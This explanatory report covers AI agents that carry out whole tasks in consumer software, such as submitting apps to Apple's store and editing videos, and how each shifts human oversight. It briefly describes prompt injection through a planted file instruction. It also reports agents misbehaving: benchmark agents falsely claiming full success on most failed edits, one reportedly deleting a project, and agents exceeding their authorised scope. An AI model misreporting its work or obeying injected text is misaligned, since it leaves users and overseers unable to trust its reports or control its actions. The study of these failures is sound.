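# AI agents that complete whole tasks in consumer software, and what happens to human oversight

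## How an agent completes a task from start to finish

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software by reading the screen or interface and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. A user gives it an instruction, such as to fill in and submit an expense report, and the agent goes through the menus, forms and dialogs that the user would otherwise have handled. If no person does any step between the instruction and the final result, the agent has completed the task end to end. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened a beta programme for computer use in 2024, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company as the pioneer. By late 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and GitHub also offered computer-use agents.

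People who do a task by hand catch some mistakes only because they happen to be looking at the work. When an agent does the task for them, they often no longer see the work as it happens. How much a person can still see depends on how the agent accesses the software and on when someone checks the work.

### The agent cycle

The model acts only through a surrounding program, the harness, which turns its output into clicks and keystrokes. The harness also passes the results back to the model and enforces any limits the developer has set. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the layer that supplies an agent's orchestration, constraints and feedback. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of work up to August 2026, treats the model, the harness, the software environment and the delegating user as separate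 parts of one system, because changing the harness alone can change what the same model achieves.

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, gives the cycle for the simplest kind of harness:

1. The harness sends the model the user's task in plain language. The model often asks for a screenshot before it does anything else.
2. The model returns one or more actions, such as a click, a drag, a scroll, a key press or some text to type.
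3. The harness carries out those actions in order, in a browser or on a desktop.
4. The harness captures the changed screen and sends it to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a reply with no action in it, which the harness treats as the final answer or as a handoff to the user.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model works in much the same way, but each request also includes a history of recent actions, according to 9to5Google's *‘Gemini 2.5 Computer Use’ model enters preview with strong web, Android performance*.

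Some engineering choices affect what a supervisor can reconstruct later. OpenAI's older preview tool returned one action per turn. The current one returns a batch, and the harness takes its screenshot after the whole batch has run. A trace (the record of an agent's steps, and sometimes its stated reasons, shown to a person) made up only of those screenshots will omit the states in between. The model may also see less detail than a person at the same machine would. *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Anthropic's documentation for screen control in its programming tool Claude Code, gives the example of a 3456 by 2234 pixel laptop display, which the software shrinks to roughly 1372 by 887 before the model receives it. If text becomes too small to read, Anthropic advises enlarging it in the application.

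The cycle ends when the model returns a response that calls for no further actions. The basic loop doesn't separately check whether a form went through or a message arrived. Zhu and Cai argue that verification has to compare the observed state of the software with what the user wanted, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is no substitute. Developers can build this comparison into the harness.

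### Routes into an application

Suppose a user asks an agent to rename the file quote_v3.pdf to quote_final.pdf and email it to a client. The agent can do this by controlling the screen, by writing and running a short program, or by using a connector, which is a software link that offers a fixed list of operations through an application programming interface (API). Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024.

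| Route | What the agent does | What a person watching the screen sees | What there is to read afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen control | Opens the folder, types the new name, fills in a message in the mail program and clicks Send | Each window as it changes, at the agent's speed | Screenshots, if the harness keeps them, and the sent message |
| Connector | Calls a "rename" and a "send message" operation, naming the file and the recipient | Usually nothing in the applications themselves | The calls and their arguments, if the harness shows them, and any log the service keeps |
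| Generated code | Writes a script and runs it | At most the script and its output | The script, its output and the changed files |

Of the ways an agent can act, clicking through the screen is the easiest for a person to watch but the hardest to check automatically. A connector call names an operation and its arguments, so the service can authenticate the caller, test whether the request is well formed and record it. A click doesn't include this information, and Zhu and Cai point out that its meaning depends on which window has the focus, on timing, on layout and on application state that may not be visible. They also say that a well-formed call can still be wrong, for instance because it names the wrong client. When an agent works through code in a software project, version control shows every changed line and a developer can often revert the change, but tests cover only part of what the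 program should do.

Agents still use screen control because it works with almost any software. GitHub (2026) added it to its Copilot assistant for older and purely graphical software that has no API, command line or MCP connection. Developers steer agents away from it when another method is available. Anthropic calls it the "broadest and slowest" method, and Claude Code tries it only after a connector, a shell command and a browser extension. OpenAI's *Use your computer with Codex* explains that Codex, the company's agent for programming and general computer work, may likewise use a plugin instead of the screen when one exists for the application.

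A single task can therefore pass through several routes, and a person who watches only one of them sees only part of what the agent does. Bonacci, DuPont and Wendt (2026), developers who sell tools for such agents, note in *Computer-Use 2.0* that an agent can "appear quiet while it changes a file through another tool". In Codex, the pane where users review edits may also not show changes made through desktop applications until the application has saved them to disk and the project tracks them, according to *Computer Use*, OpenAI's documentation for the Codex app. Zhu and Cai want the same rules and record-keeping across every route, since otherwise an agent that falls back on the screen would bypass the controls on the connector.

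### Background operation

Early computer-use agents took over the pointer and keyboard, so anyone who ran one on a laptop had to wait for it to finish. Developers mostly ran their agents in separate virtual machines instead. Bonacci and colleagues date the break from this pattern to April 2026, when OpenAI let Codex work in one window while the user worked in another. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced on 16 April that the agent had its own cursor and that several could run in parallel on one Mac. The next day, MacStories' hands-on account, *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, confirmed that the agents' cursors did not bring applications to the front.

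Bonacci and colleagues explain how their open-source driver, released six days after OpenAI's announcement, handles the same problem. The agent requests the state of one window and receives a screenshot and the accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, fields and labels that operating systems provide for screen readers and similar aids. It first tries to operate a control through that list. If the list is too sparse, it clicks at a position in the window. If that fails, the driver raises the window for a few milliseconds, clicks, and restores the user's previous focus. After each action, the driver reports whether the effect was confirmed, impossible to verify or probably absent.

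Claude Code uses the older arrangement. It hides other applications while the agent works, allows one session per machine and lets the user abort with the Escape key. The user has to wait to use the computer for anything else, and so has little reason not to watch. When an agent runs in the background, the user can still check on it but has other work on the screen. The task can then easily become an unattended run, a stretch of execution during which no person is watching.

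Later products made it ordinary for users to be away while the agent works. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reported in May that users could send Codex a task from their phone and have it operate applications on a locked Mac with the screen off. OpenAI's documentation says that Codex covers every display during such a session and locks the Mac again if it detects local keyboard or pointer input. Someone at the desk can therefore interrupt the agent but cannot see on that screen what it is doing. The documentation also advises users to stay present for payments, passwords and account settings. On 29 September, Riley's *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026) described OpenAI's Dots, which have their own computers in the cloud and can work while the user's machine is offline. Deutscher's *Google adds computer use capabilities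 to Gemini’s Mac app* (2026) reports that Meta's agent Muse can also work while the user's machine is offline.

### What a manual step did

When a person does a task by hand, each step does some of the work and gives them a chance to notice an error. Some steps also commit the result, which means they put it into effect for other people or systems. This division is an analytical device, not a research finding, but it helps distinguish what an agent replaces from what it removes without replacing.

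If the user sends the quote herself, she has to find the file before she can rename it, and she may see a quote_v4.pdf saved in the same folder that morning. When she types "Mar" in the mail program's address field, it offers two people called Martin. Looking for the file takes effort but gives her a good chance of noticing something, while typing the new name takes effort and gives her almost no such chance. Clicking Send takes almost no effort and makes all the earlier steps final.

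An agent can do all of the work and leave only the final step to the user. Exame's *Uma semana com os dots* (2026) describes a one-week trial of Dots in which the agent sorted a reporter's mailbox and left the reporter to press the final delete button. Users also notice things when they do the work themselves, and this is harder to preserve because nobody planned it. A user can delete a batch that an agent has sorted without having looked at each message, and so may know much less about what they are deleting than if they had sorted it themselves.

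People also make mistakes when they do the task by hand, such as renaming the wrong file when they are tired. An agent that lists the folder could notice the newer file, quote_v4.pdf, and ask about it, though whether it does so is an empirical question. But because the agent now sends the old file, the user no longer comes across the newer one while doing it themselves.

### Before, during and after

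A review point is a moment when a person can inspect the agent's work and stop or change it. It can come before an action, during the run or after the agent produces a result, and the person has quite different information at each stage.

Before the agent acts, the harness can show an approval prompt, a request that a person allow one proposed action. If the person refuses, there is nothing to undo. But the person has to rely on the prompt's description of the action. OpenAI advises developers to state what data the agent will share, who will receive it and why. With that information, the user could notice that the agent had picked the wrong Martin, but not that a newer version of the quote exists, unless the agent had found it and mentioned it. Some prompts provide even less information because they cover access to an application without specifying what the agent will do there.

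By monitoring a run, the user can see the sequence of steps, including things that no prompt would mention. She could spot quote_v4.pdf in the folder if she looked at the right second, but the agent's speed makes this harder. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that GPT-6 Astra can work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed", as Forlini reports. Watching also takes up the time that delegation was supposed to save.

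When a person inspects the result, they see the actual file or message. Bonacci and colleagues prefer to score agents this way, arguing that a moving cursor is poor evidence of progress and that the outcome lies in the saved files and the state of the application. Inspection also worked in the Exame trial, where the agent built a calendar and the reporter had to check its dates, times and events before using it professionally. The calendar was private, so any error only had to be corrected. In the quote example, the client would already have the wrong version by the time the user found it in her sent mail.

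Products can combine all of these. Magentic-UI, a research prototype, has joint planning, approval of actions and verification of final answers. Zhu and Cai conclude that its tests do not show whether supervision built on many approvals stays effective over long periods or when there are many tasks.

### Reversibility, authorised scope and prompt injection

Reversibility is how easily someone can undo an action. Irreversible actions, such as sending, paying, publishing or deleting without a backup, are impossible to undo, or very hard or expensive to undo. Renaming the quote is reversible, so someone can check the name afterward, but a check after the agent emails the quote comes too late.

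The surrounding software can change whether an action can be undone, sometimes only for a while. Google's Gemini app for Mac copies every file that its agent handles and deletes the copies when the user starts a new task or after 24 hours, according to TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac*. A user who discovers a spoiled spreadsheet the same afternoon can restore it if she hasn't started another task, but the copies can't undo sending a message.

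Authorised scope is the set of actions that the user has allowed, expressly or by clear implication. The request to email the quote implies permission to open the mail program, but not to delete the older versions for tidiness. Technical permission is usually much wider. Once a user lets an agent control the mail program, it can do anything that permission covers, and OpenAI warns that websites may treat its clicks and submissions as coming from the user's account. An agent can also exceed its scope through steps that are each permitted because, as Zhu and Cai observe, those steps may together do something that nobody permitted.

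Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction from its user. If the quote contained a line asking the reader to forward all other quotes to an outside address, an agent that obeyed would be following whoever wrote that line. This can happen because the model receives both the user's request and the file's contents as input. OpenAI therefore advises developers to count only direct instructions from the user as permission and to treat websites, PDFs, emails and on-screen warnings as untrusted, however urgent they look. Claude Code also has some built-in protection. Anthropic keeps the terminal window out of the screenshots so that the session's own prompts cannot feed back into the model, and has the agent's actions checked for signs of injection.

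### Products at the end of 2026

Forlini wrote in September 2026 that computer use was not yet a mainstream part of working life for most people. Releases since then have widened access. GitHub opened a public preview of computer use for macOS and Windows on 1 October. On 19 November Google released it in the Gemini app for Mac to paying subscribers in the United States, and Deutscher reports that it supports tasks of dozens of actions across local applications and web services. The agent works in an isolated background window. According to Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*, users can watch a live preview, pause the agent and approve key actions. These releases don't show how often the agents succeed, which benchmarks are needed to measure.

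By early December OpenAI had extended Dots from its more expensive Pro plan to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, including those in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. Albeu's *Pas SHBA-së, OpenAI sjell agjentin Dot për abonentët e ChatGPT* noted that competing agents from Meta and Anthropic were not yet available in Europe. By then Dots could use more than 10,000 plugins and sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager. OpenAI had also added a view where users can watch tasks in progress and stop them. Plus subscribers in the United States could let the agent make purchases.

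## Submitting an app to a store

To publish an iPhone app, a developer registers it, uploads it, describes it and answers questions about it in App Store Connect, Apple's website for managing apps. Apple then reviews the submission before the public can download the app. According to the makers of two recent tools, an agent can now do most of the developer's part.

Bitrig is an AI app builder for Apple devices. In July, Macomber (2026) announced in *Bitrig Can Now Publish Your Apps to the App Store* that users can hand over a single step or say "get this ready for the App Store" and let Bitrig run the whole process. The open-source program asc, by the developer Rudrank Riyam, controls App Store Connect through typed commands. Callstack, a software company, reports that Riyam began the project to fetch feedback from TestFlight, Apple's service for distributing test versions, without opening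 the website. The project's home page, *Automate App Store Connect*, now lists 23 sets of instructions that coding agents can load.

These descriptions are the makers' own claims about what the tools do, and they don't show how often the tools succeed. The asc home page also quotes a developer, Thomas Ricouard, who gave Codex access through asc and says he went from nothing configured to Apple's beta review in under two minutes. The maker chose that quotation, and it is about a test version rather than a store release.

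Suppose a developer asks an agent to put her app in the App Store. The app records runs, shows them to the user's friends on a map, and contains code from an outside analytics company.

### From app record to screenshots

The agent starts with the app record, which holds the app's name and its bundle ID, a unique identifier. Apple has no public API for creating this record, so asc's instructions, as reproduced in Cursor Directory's *ASC CLI*, have the agent fill in the web form while the developer is signed in. If she filled in the form herself, she might notice that she was in a client's account instead of her own. Riyam's *Changelog* lists a September 2026 change to asc that partly replaces this check. Some of its commands now stop when an account belongs to several teams and the request doesn't make clear which one to use. A mistake at this stage does little harm, because the public can't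 see the record.

Signing a compiled app, or build, attaches a certificate that identifies its developer. Bitrig signs the build for the user. A developer who signed it by hand might notice that it requests a capability it doesn't need, such as access to health data, though many would click through without checking. Signing again with the right settings fixes most errors. When asc re-signs a build, it writes a new file and leaves the original unchanged.

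Both tools can then upload the build. Apple tells developers to test on a real device first, and a person about to upload has a reason to open the app once more. asc can run automated tests and install the build on a connected phone, but automated tests only cover what someone thought to test. Uploading doesn't publish the app, so the developer can replace a bad build with a new one.

Bitrig keeps the listing text in the project, where the user and the agent can both edit it, and sends it to Apple with one click. asc checks the text for placeholders, repeated phrases and broken links, and has a strict setting that turns warnings about the text into blockers. These checks catch careless text better than false text. If the agent falsely wrote that the running app measures heart rate, the sentence would pass. The developer probably wouldn't have written it, since she knows what she built. She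 can correct the description later, but some people may already have downloaded the app because of it.

Macomber calls screenshots "the most tedious part of any submission". Bitrig opens the app, moves through it and takes them for several device sizes and languages. A developer who takes them herself has to look at every important screen, so she may notice a German label that runs off its button or a real friend's name on the map. The name would also break Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, which tell developers to show fictional account information instead of a real person's data. asc can collect all the screenshots in an offline report without uploading them. A developer who opens the report sees some of what she would have seen while taking them by hand. She can also replace the screenshots later, but a real name may have been public in the meantime.

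### Declarations in the account holder's name

Apple also requires the developer to declare facts about the app. The table lists four of these declarations and what each answer would depend on for the running app.

| Declaration | What the developer has to state | What the answer depends on here |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Which data the app and its partners' code collect, and whether they link it to users or track them with it | What the analytics company receives and does with it |
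| Age rating | Whether the app has certain content or features, such as a social feed, location sharing or dating | How the friends' map works |
| Medical-device status | Whether the app is a regulated medical device | What the developer intends the app for, and any registration with a regulator |
| Export | Whether the app uses encryption that export rules cover | Which encryption the app and its libraries contain |

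Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store* requires developers to answer privacy questions to submit new apps and updates. Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, a developer news page, adds questions about location sharing and dating to the age-rating form from 16 November 2026 and requires answers for every app by 12 January 2027. New apps in the Health & Fitness category already need a medical-device status if the developer distributes them in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or the United States.

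Macomber doesn't mention privacy, age-rating or export answers, so Bitrig's "whole process" may leave them to the user. Callstack does list privacy fields among the things agents can handle through asc. A separate program with a similar name, *asc cli*, manages the age rating and produces output meant for agents. AppDab, a third-party app for managing App Store Connect, added a setting for the export declaration in September 2025. Its release notes show that outside software can submit the answer, but they don't show that an agent has done so.

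Developers could automate these forms before the current agents existed. fastlane, an established tool for releasing mobile apps, can upload privacy answers from a file, which it can create from the developer's responses to a series of questions. The developer still supplies the facts when using fastlane, but an agent can supply them too.

A false declaration is much harder to find than a broken build, because someone notices when the app crashes. If the agent wrongly declares that the app collects no data, the app still works normally, and the developer can test every button without noticing that the analytics code is sending data in the background. Apple also requires the privacy policy to explain how long the developer keeps data and to confirm that partners protect it equally well. Those facts are in contracts and on servers, so testing the app can't reveal them.

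The account holder is responsible for the answers, no matter who fills in the form. In its guidelines, Apple holds developers responsible for everything in the app, including analytics services and other outside code, and tells them to answer the age-rating questions honestly. It warns that a wrong rating could lead to an inquiry from government regulators. In Brazil, location sharing requires a rating of A16, so a mistaken "no" about that feature could leave the running app open to children it should exclude.

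An agent might still answer some questions better than the developer would. Digital Trends' *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple's App Store* reports that many people now publishing apps have no coding background. They may not know which outside libraries their app contains, but an agent can find these by searching the code. Instructions hosted on SkillsMP for Blitz, another app-publishing tool, tell the agent to ask the user what data the app collects, and to analyse the source code if the user is unsure. The agent should then show the proposed changes, apply them and publish them.

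The instructions are weakest when the user is confident but wrong. If the developer says that her app collects nothing, they give the agent no clear reason to look at the code. Safer instructions would have the agent search the code every time and ask her about each library it found. She would then have to think about the analytics company, as the form would have made her do. The agent would still have to ask her what the company does with the data, because the code wouldn't show that.

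The developer can correct a wrong privacy answer. Apple's *App Store Connect Help* explains how to edit and republish the responses, which updates the product page. But people who installed the app after reading the old answers have already shared their data.

### Who may submit

Under guideline 4.2.6, Apple rejects apps made with "a commercialized template or app generation service" unless the provider of the app's content submits them directly. The service may instead publish one app that holds all its clients' content, such as a restaurant finder with a page for each restaurant. Apple originally banned all apps made with these services, but relaxed the rule in December 2017 after small businesses complained (MacRumors, 2017).

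Apple's wording doesn't make clear whether a coding agent counts as an app generation service. One rejection suggests that who owns the account matters most. In *What it means that the app Was not directly submitted*, a question on Apple's developer forum, the maker of a radio app quotes a notice from Apple saying that the owner of the business or brand had not submitted the app directly. The maker adds that in 2019 Apple began requiring each content owner to have a separate developer account. On this reading, an agent that works in the runner app developer's own account would comply, but an app-building company that submitted her app under its own name would not. Some developers are unsure how far the rule extends. In *Guidelines 4.2.6 and 4.3*, another forum question, a company that makes branded apps for studios asks whether the rule covers only app-building products or every app made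 for a client.

For banking, healthcare, gambling and other highly regulated services, Apple wants the legal entity that provides the service to submit the app, not an individual developer. Apple's *App Review* lists submission by the wrong entity as a common problem. An agent that uses whichever account is signed in could make this mistake even if the app itself has no faults.

None of this bans AI-written software. In March 2026, Apple told MacRumors that it has no rules specifically against "vibe coding" apps, which let people build software by describing what they want (*Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps*, 2026). It pointed instead to an existing rule against apps downloading code that changes what they do.

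### Submission and release

An example in asc's *Automate App Store Connect* uses a single command, ending with a "confirm" flag, to upload a build and submit it for review. An agent can add the flag itself, so the flag doesn't prove that a person approved the submission. Whether a person gets an approval prompt first depends on the agent's harness and its settings.

A developer who submits by hand goes through the listing, the build and the declarations before she reaches the submit button, often in one sitting, so she has a chance to notice if they don't match. Bitrig also lets users make a fix, upload it, write the release notes and submit from an iPhone, where there is less room to compare the three. ShipThatApp's *Releasing with the asc CLI*, a guide for people who build on a ready-made app, warns that asc automates the manual checklist but doesn't replace it. Developers who use asc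 still have to check that people can delete their accounts and restore purchases, and that the app explains why it wants the camera.

Apple lets developers remove problem items from a submission and continue with the rest, so submitting is partly reversible. But Apple tightened its spam rule in June 2026, and developers who keep submitting kinds of apps it considers low-effort may now lose their membership of its developer programme (MacRumors, *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps*, 2026). An agent that quickly produces and submits variants of an app could put the developer's whole account at risk before the developer has looked at them.

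The developer can set a future release date, which leaves time to check the approved version again. Otherwise, the store may release the app as soon as it is approved, without anyone having to do anything more. Withdrawing the app from the store doesn't remove it from phones where it is already installed. An update can repair a fault, but it has to go through review too. Apple offers faster review for critical bugs.

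### What Apple's review can find

Apple says it scans every app for malware and has experts review each one. Reviewers need a working app, a demo account if there is a login, and notes on anything that isn't obvious. According to *App Review*, more than 40% of unresolved issues concern completeness, which includes crashes, placeholder content and missing information. A reviewer can find these problems by opening the app, without knowing how the developer made it.

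Reviewers also compare the app with its listing. The maker of a planning app describes in Wiseday's *Apple won't let me show my app* how Apple rejected a release because most of its screenshots didn't show the app in use. He disagreed, and suspected that the reviewer had picked the reason from a menu, but he could see what the rejection referred to and change it. Reviewers would check an agent's screenshots in the same way.

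But Apple doesn't know what the developer wanted. Suppose she asked for a map that only chosen friends can see, and the agent built one that every user can see. The agent then wrote in the listing that people can share their runs with the community. The listing matches the app, so a reviewer has no reason to object. The developer could have caught the error by reading the listing, since only she knows what she wanted.

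Review also covers only what the app does at the time of review. Apple acknowledges that some developers hide harmful content that becomes active after approval, and it recently made the rule against this a separate guideline, 2.5.19. It says that last year it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety issues and terminated more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. Those figures count only what Apple caught, so they don't measure how much got through. An honest developer's privacy answers can also become false after approval if the analytics company starts collecting more data, and a reviewer would see no change.

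### More apps to review

*The Vibe Coding Effect?*, Tilley's article in The Information, cites estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that 235,800 new apps appeared in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025. Reports that repeated the figure sometimes changed its meaning. In April, Small (2026) wrote in *App Store Submissions Have Surged 84%* that submissions had risen by that much "in a single quarter". Tilley's comparison is with the year before, and it counts new apps that reached the store, not everything developers sent to Apple.

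Small also reported that approval times had grown from 24 hours to as long as 30 days. Apple disputed this and said it processes 90% of submissions within 48 hours. InfoCity's *Вайб-кодинг создает проблемы в App Store* (2026) gave an average of 1.5 days. The *App Review* page gives a figure of 90% in less than 24 hours.

The load appears to have kept growing. *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026) cites a statement at Apple's developer conference in June that developers were submitting more than 1,000 apps an hour. Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that by October it was processing an average of 378,000 submissions a week, or about 2,250 an hour (*App Store review times are being dragged down*, 2026). The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. Apple still gave the average review time as 1.5 days, with 14 hours for minor updates.

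Several small and mid-sized game studios told Mobilegamer.biz that they were waiting weeks for review. They spoke anonymously and had contacted the site to complain, so their experience may not be typical, but it is consistent with Apple's average. Apple said that it prioritizes updates to existing apps and that some new apps need more scrutiny. A studio with an established game had seen no change in review times for its updates. If Apple's 90% figure still held in October, the other 10% would be almost 38,000 submissions a week. A first-time developer with an agent-built app is more likely to be in that group than a company updating an existing app.

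The same studios saw no slowdown at Google Play. Google approved five apps from one studio within 24 hours, while the same apps waited at Apple for over a week. It's unclear from this whether Google has more capacity or checks less. According to Draftbit, an app builder that uploads to both stores, Google also verifies the developer's account, requires a listing, screenshots and a privacy policy, and can reject the app. Draftbit builds, signs and uploads the app, and the developer deals with any rejection unless she pays for help.

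Apple has responded to the volume of submissions partly by automating more of its review. InfoCity reported in April that Apple used its own AI systems for this, while the review team said that human control remained decisive on safety. In October Apple confirmed that it had expanded automation and added safeguards against repeated submissions with the same unresolved problems. One studio complained that its rejections seemed automated and were based on wrong conclusions, and that its test accounts and notes had been overlooked. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store from 2009 to 2016, was more worried about harmful apps than low-effort ones. According to Digital Trends, he told the New York Times that so many submissions make it easier for bad actors to get something harmful past reviewers.

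## Editing and publishing a video

Apple's reviewers look at an app before the public can download it, but a video usually goes online without anyone at the hosting site watching it first. The person who publishes the video therefore has the last chance to find a mistake.

Suppose the developer of the running app wants a one-minute video to advertise it. She has used three cameras to film a long interview with a runner, has some shots of a group run, and asks an agent to edit the footage and put the result on YouTube. In the interview, the runner says, "It's the best running app I've used, if you turn the map off."

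### From raw footage to a finished file

Editors usually start by sorting the footage. In June Adobe released a public beta of an AI assistant for Premiere, its video-editing program. According to The Decoder's *Adobe adds AI agents to Photoshop, Premiere, and more Creative Cloud apps*, it could sort clips into folders, rename them in batches and identify the questions in an interview. To do this dull work by hand, the developer would have to open most of the clips, and she might come across a man in the group run who had asked her not to film him. If the agent sorts the clips, she can still open that one but no longer has a reason to.

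The agent then transcribes the interview. It picks words in the text and uses their timestamps to cut the video.

People on camera often break off a sentence and start again, and the editor has to keep the right version. *RoughCut-Bench* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 84 transcripts in which professionals had marked what to cut. Several of the researchers work at ByteDance, which makes the editing app CapCut. The best model removed the false start and kept the intended version in only 53.7% of cases. Fillers such as "uh" were easier to find. GPT-5.5 caught 91% of them, but for every ten it removed correctly, it also cut about fifteen words that should have stayed. All eight models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

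The next step is the rough cut, the first full assembly, which leaves out most of what the runner said. Zhao and colleagues also had the models cut longer passages that the professionals considered dispensable, such as digressions. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, but about 35% of the words it cut as dispensable should have stayed. An agent could easily cut "if you turn the map off", because the sentence sounds complete without it. One developer of an agent for Premiere leaves this step to people. Digital Production's *Automation Agent for Premiere* (2026) describes giving the agent project information and limited permissions, but not "the creative edit".

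Sound and colour corrections are easier to review, since the developer can hear whether a hum has gone, but agents still have trouble finding the fault. In *AgenticVBench*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents videos with a defect in one passage and a complaint, worded like a client's, that didn't say where the defect was. In 65% of the failures they classified, the agent produced a working file but picked the wrong stretch of video, often missing by 15 seconds or more.

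Captions usually come from the same transcript used to cut the video. If the software transcribed the app's name incorrectly, the captions will repeat the error, and an agent that compares them with the transcript won't detect it.

Agents are most reliable at exporting the video. *Timeline-Bench* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) tested 16 agents on editing videos from raw material. The agents delivered a video in 863 of 896 attempts, and only 6 of those videos failed the checks on format, length and soundtrack.

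### How an agent perceives footage

Most agents don't watch footage as a person does. They read a transcript and look at still frames taken at intervals.

A transcript leaves out tone, laughter and most background noise, so an ironic compliment can look sincere, but it is still much better than having no information about the sound. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the agents that worked through code could transcribe speech and missed 5.9% of the spoken lines their instructions required. Another agent, GPT-6 Astra operating the editing program DaVinci Resolve by screen control, couldn't hear the audio and missed 41.5%. It also left in sounds that anyone listening would have noticed. One of the video editors who judged the results complained that "you can hear the command 'Action!'"

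Stills don't show what happens between them, and a single still can't show whether the speaker's lips match the words. Zhao and colleagues compared taking one frame every two seconds with taking one every second. At the lower rate, the model's highlights matched the professionals' about a sixth less well when the user had set requirements for the video. The highlights lasted around three seconds on average, so the model received only one or two frames of a typical one.

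Some models can process video and audio together. In a guide by Kinescope, a video company, Claude Code does the editing but passes example videos to Google's Gemini because it can't watch them itself. Kinescope recommends splitting long videos into windows of about three minutes so that Gemini doesn't skip short moments, which suggests that this method misses things too. Cao and colleagues point out that a model can use only what its harness gives it, so a model that can watch video may still receive only stills.

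Adobe's *Premiere AI Assistant FAQs* (2026) says the assistant gets its information through Premiere's own tools, including transcripts, clip data and an automatic analysis of the footage. Even an agent that saw and heard all the footage wouldn't know that the man in the group run had asked not to be in the film, unless he said so on camera.

### Makers' claims, demonstrations and tests

OpenAI describes an example much like the developer's video in *GPT‑6 Astra*, an announcement for business customers. It says two of its teams used Astra and Codex to make a promotional video from three hours of multicamera footage. The teams' involvement could have ranged from one instruction to days of corrections. OpenAI doesn't say who chose the takes, how many versions the teams rejected or who uploaded the result, so the example doesn't show that Astra and Codex completed the whole task themselves.

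Even when someone says an agent did everything, a person may still have done a lot of work. In *I Edited This Video 100% With Codex*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes making a video without a timeline editor, by "chatting back and forth" with Codex. Codex carried out the edits, while the user asked for changes along the way.

Journalists have seen parts of Adobe's expanded assistant, which the company presented in November at its annual conference, Adobe MAX. In Digital Camera World's *Adobe Premiere can now sync your cameras, generate soundtracks* (2026), a reporter describes watching it sync three camera angles and their sound after a single instruction. Creative Bloq (2026) reports that it adjusted colour and exposure across a whole sequence in a demonstration. Adobe also says it can assemble a sequence from the best takes, but neither reporter describes seeing this.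 Adobe ran the demonstrations itself, so they show what the assistant can do under favourable conditions. According to No Film School's *A Quick Look at How Adobe’s New AI Assistant* (2026), the assistant seems capable of simple tasks, but complex edits would need much more testing.

CapCut makes larger claims and has shown less evidence for them. Crónica (2026), a Mexican newspaper, reports on a company presentation of CapCut's desktop program in November. CapCut said that its Omni Agent can coordinate production from start to finish from a single idea, and that a second tool, EditPilot, turns instructions into edits on a timeline. It also said that people keep strategic control. Consumer365's promotional press release *How to Make Videos with Codex (2026)* (2026) makes a more modest claim, that CapCut working with Codex produces a rough cut for the creator to revise.

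The main independent test is Gupta and colleagues' benchmark, though it tested general-purpose agents, not Adobe's or CapCut's. The researchers, who work at a start-up, gave each agent 56 editing jobs. A job counted as complete only if the video met every technical and written requirement and passed a quality test against a professional's edit. They calibrated the quality test on the judgments of 43 video editors. The best agent, Astra in Codex with general editing advice, completed 26.8% of the jobs. It completed 21.4% without the advice, and only 3.6% when it controlled the screen in DaVinci Resolve. Each agent had one try per job, so small differences between the top scores mean little.

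These percentages are low mainly because the standard is high. Of the 771 unsuccessful attempts, 562 failed only the quality test, and Astra in Codex met all the other requirements in 48 of its 56 jobs even without the advice. An agent could probably make the developer a video that follows her instructions, but a professional would usually make a better one. She shouldn't rely on the agent's own assessment, because the agents' final messages claimed full success for 95.5% of the edits that failed a test.

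### Reviewing a timeline or a finished file

Premiere and CapCut both leave the user with an editable timeline, which shows the clips in order on separate tracks for picture, sound and text. The developer can drag out the end of the runner's clip to hear the words the agent removed. Adobe says the assistant's edits also appear in Premiere's undo history, so she can step back through them. Undo is less help if an agent deletes the whole project, as one reportedly did with a television edit.

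A finished file doesn't contain the removed words. But it is what the audience will see, including any export faults, so she needs to watch it even if the timeline looked fine.

The timeline is incomplete too, since it contains only the clips that the agent used. The developer has to go back to the folders to see what the agent left out. She may also miss changes as they happen, because users can keep editing while Adobe's assistant works in the background, according to No Film School. Kinescope's instructions reduce this problem by requiring the agent to build each version as a new sequence, keep the user's manual edits and say what it couldn't check.

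She would have to read the trace to find out how the agent made its edit. In one task from Cao and colleagues, agents turned a long video into a short one. In the highest-scoring attempt, the agent made a 60-second video without inspecting the source film. A reviewer who saw only the finished video could have liked it and assumed that the agent had watched the film.

### Errors that a viewing doesn't reveal

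The developer can find some mistakes by watching the whole video with the sound on, but she needs information from outside the video to find others.

| Error | Does a viewing reveal it? | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A cut-off word | Yes | The finished video |
| A frozen picture | Yes | The finished video |
| Important footage left out | No, unless she remembers it | The unused clips |
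| A quotation altered by cutting | Not if the cut is smooth | The full answer in the interview |
| A person who didn't consent | No | The release form or the person's messages |
| Music whose licence excludes commercial use | No | The licence and the purpose of the video |

Software can find some visible and audible faults. Kinescope tells the agent to check every version for frozen frames and cut-off words, and Gupta and colleagues' tests automatically reject a video that is mostly silent or frozen.

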